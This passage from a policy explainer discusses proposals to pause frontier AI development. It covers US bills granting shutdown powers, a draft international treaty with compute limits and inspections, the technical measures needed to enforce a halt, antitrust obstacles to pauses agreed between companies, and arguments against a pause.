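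The bill's procedure is better than the one Anthropic faced. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. The company could ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need, and the government would have to verify the shutdown. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

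The Act applies to systems that would take more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices, to develop. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times the threshold in the Sanders bill. Llama 3.1 would probably fall below the Act's limit. But officials would have to update the definition every year, so they could lower the limit as training became more efficient. The actions the bill lists are for stopping a running model, and officials probably could not use the power against a training run.

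### Prospects in Congress

Both bills will lapse if they have not passed before a new Congress meets in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

President Trump will still be in office, and he opposes what he described at the United Nations in September as a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If he vetoed a pause, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. A bill normally needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators even to reach his desk. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill but that it faced long odds. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

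A shutdown power has a better chance of passing because it has sponsors from both parties and would not restrict most companies until something went wrong. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses catastrophic risks. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. A serious accident could change these odds quickly, as the second 737 MAX crash changed the FAA's position within days.

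In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, against superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law there.

### A draft treaty

A national pause does not bind developers abroad. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published the full text of a proposed international agreement that would bind developers abroad and that the United States and China would lead.

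Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders threshold, and fine-tuning above 10²³. These limits would have made training DeepSeek-V3 illegal. Members would also have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance.

To make this verifiable, members would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. The limit is low so that a hidden cluster would be of little use. At the speed used above, 16 chips would need about five years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ operations. Members would also prohibit research that makes training more efficient, since efficiency gains would make a fixed threshold less useful over time.

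A member that suspected cheating could ask for an explanation and call for an inspection. If there were credible evidence that any country was building superintelligence, members could take protective action, potentially including sabotage or force. This is the weakest part of the draft legally, because countries that have not joined have not agreed to it, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Treating a training run as an armed attack would require a very broad reading of self-defence.

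A member could leave the treaty on a year's notice, during which it would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. A government leaving to build dangerous AI would be unlikely to cooperate, but the notice period would still give other members time to respond. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice.

The halt would last until AI could be developed safely, but there is no accepted way to tell when that is. The drafters admit that their plan would give up the American lead, sacrifice useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they think the AI race is more dangerous. Governments would have to share that view to accept such terms, and in the United States two-thirds of the Senate would normally have to approve the treaty. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed starting with a more modest agreement with China on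 basic inspections and safety standards.

### What authorities would have to see and switch off

To enforce a halt on any legal basis, officials have to know where the chips are and what they are used for. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, divide the task into restricting training, later fine-tuning and inference (running a finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, stopping new training does not help, so officials have to control the computers that can run it.

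Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures and rate how ready the technology for each one is. They see no technological hurdle for 15 of them. Another 12 need significant work, and eight have no working prototype.

| Task | No technological hurdle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving AI chips into a few registered sites | Chips that report their own location |
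| Control their use | Monitoring or restrictions at the data centre | Chips that can run models but not train them | Controls in the chips or in software |
| Stop new supply | Detecting and shutting down chip factories | Restricting equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Stop models spreading | Limiting open release | Protecting weights from theft | Models that nobody can fine-tune |

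These ratings are the researchers' preliminary judgments and cover only the technology. Governments know how to inspect a data centre, for example, but no international body has inspectors with the right to enter one and check how much training it has done. An early pause would have to rely on declared sites, human inspectors, company records and whistleblowers. That might be enough within one country, where a few companies own most of the largest clusters and courts can make them produce documents. It would be much less reliable between rival countries.

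Barnett and colleagues also propose stopping the production of advanced AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make them, and satellite images and electricity use can show whether a factory is operating. Rival governments could therefore check compliance without inspecting each other's models. The plan doesn't cover chips that already exist, so it becomes less effective the longer governments wait.

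### Pauses agreed between companies

If governments do not act, developers could agree to pause, but each wants to know that the others will do the same. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms.

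American antitrust law makes it risky for them to turn this into an agreement. Violations of the main statute, the Sherman Act, can be crimes, and injured customers can claim three times their losses.

A good safety argument may not protect developers who agree to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society defended its rule against engineers competing on price by telling the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is beneficial and leaves exceptions to Congress. Developers could answer that they were only agreeing on safety tests, which industries often do lawfully. That would be believable if each company could release a model as soon as it passed, but much less so if they all agreed to stop at today's level.

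There are several ways to reduce the risk:

- **A new exemption.** Congress could allow developers to coordinate on safety under supervision. This is the clearest solution, but it requires a statute.
- **The Defense Production Act.** The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work.
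- **A review letter.** The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge their plan. The letter does not stop customers or states from suing.
- **Joint lobbying.** Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that rivals may campaign together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to pause them all.

A company can also stop on its own, as OpenAI did. But an offer to pause if a named competitor does too may look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. A conditional promise is probably safest when it depends on a government rule.

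### The case against a general pause

Opponents mainly worry about foreign competitors. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind, a pause as long as the 38-month halt on virus research would give them time to overtake American developers.

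The sponsors would respond that the bill directs the government to seek agreements abroad and to use measures such as export controls. Foreign developers also learn from American models and research, so they would probably slow down somewhat. Whether this is enough depends on which danger is the main concern. A pause by one country could make things worse if the main fear is that a hostile government will get powerful AI first, but building it first gives no protection if nobody can control it. A government worried about both dangers would have more reason to seek a joint pause than to act alone.

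A pause would also delay any benefits of the next models. Casar himself hopes for medical breakthroughs. Suppose delaying new treatments by a year led to a million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the pause would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one in 8,000 to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. Nobody can show that a particular pause would achieve this, though supporters may think it easy, and a badly timed pause could even increase the risk. Medical research would be delayed less if researchers could keep using existing models and specialised medical models that fall below the threshold.

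Computing power could accumulate during a pause. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the amount available for AI would grow tenfold in two years. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause, they might then start training runs ten times larger than before, skipping the intermediate models from which regulators could have learned. But companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training, and the department could make them increase the size of their runs gradually. Limiting chip production would address the problem more directly, though it would also slow many harmless uses of AI.

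Critics can cite the commercial whaling moratorium, which has lasted decades past its promised review, to argue that a temporary pause could drag on. Congress could guard against this by setting an expiry date or giving the department a firm deadline for its rules. American courts can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires, so companies could sue if the department missed the deadline.
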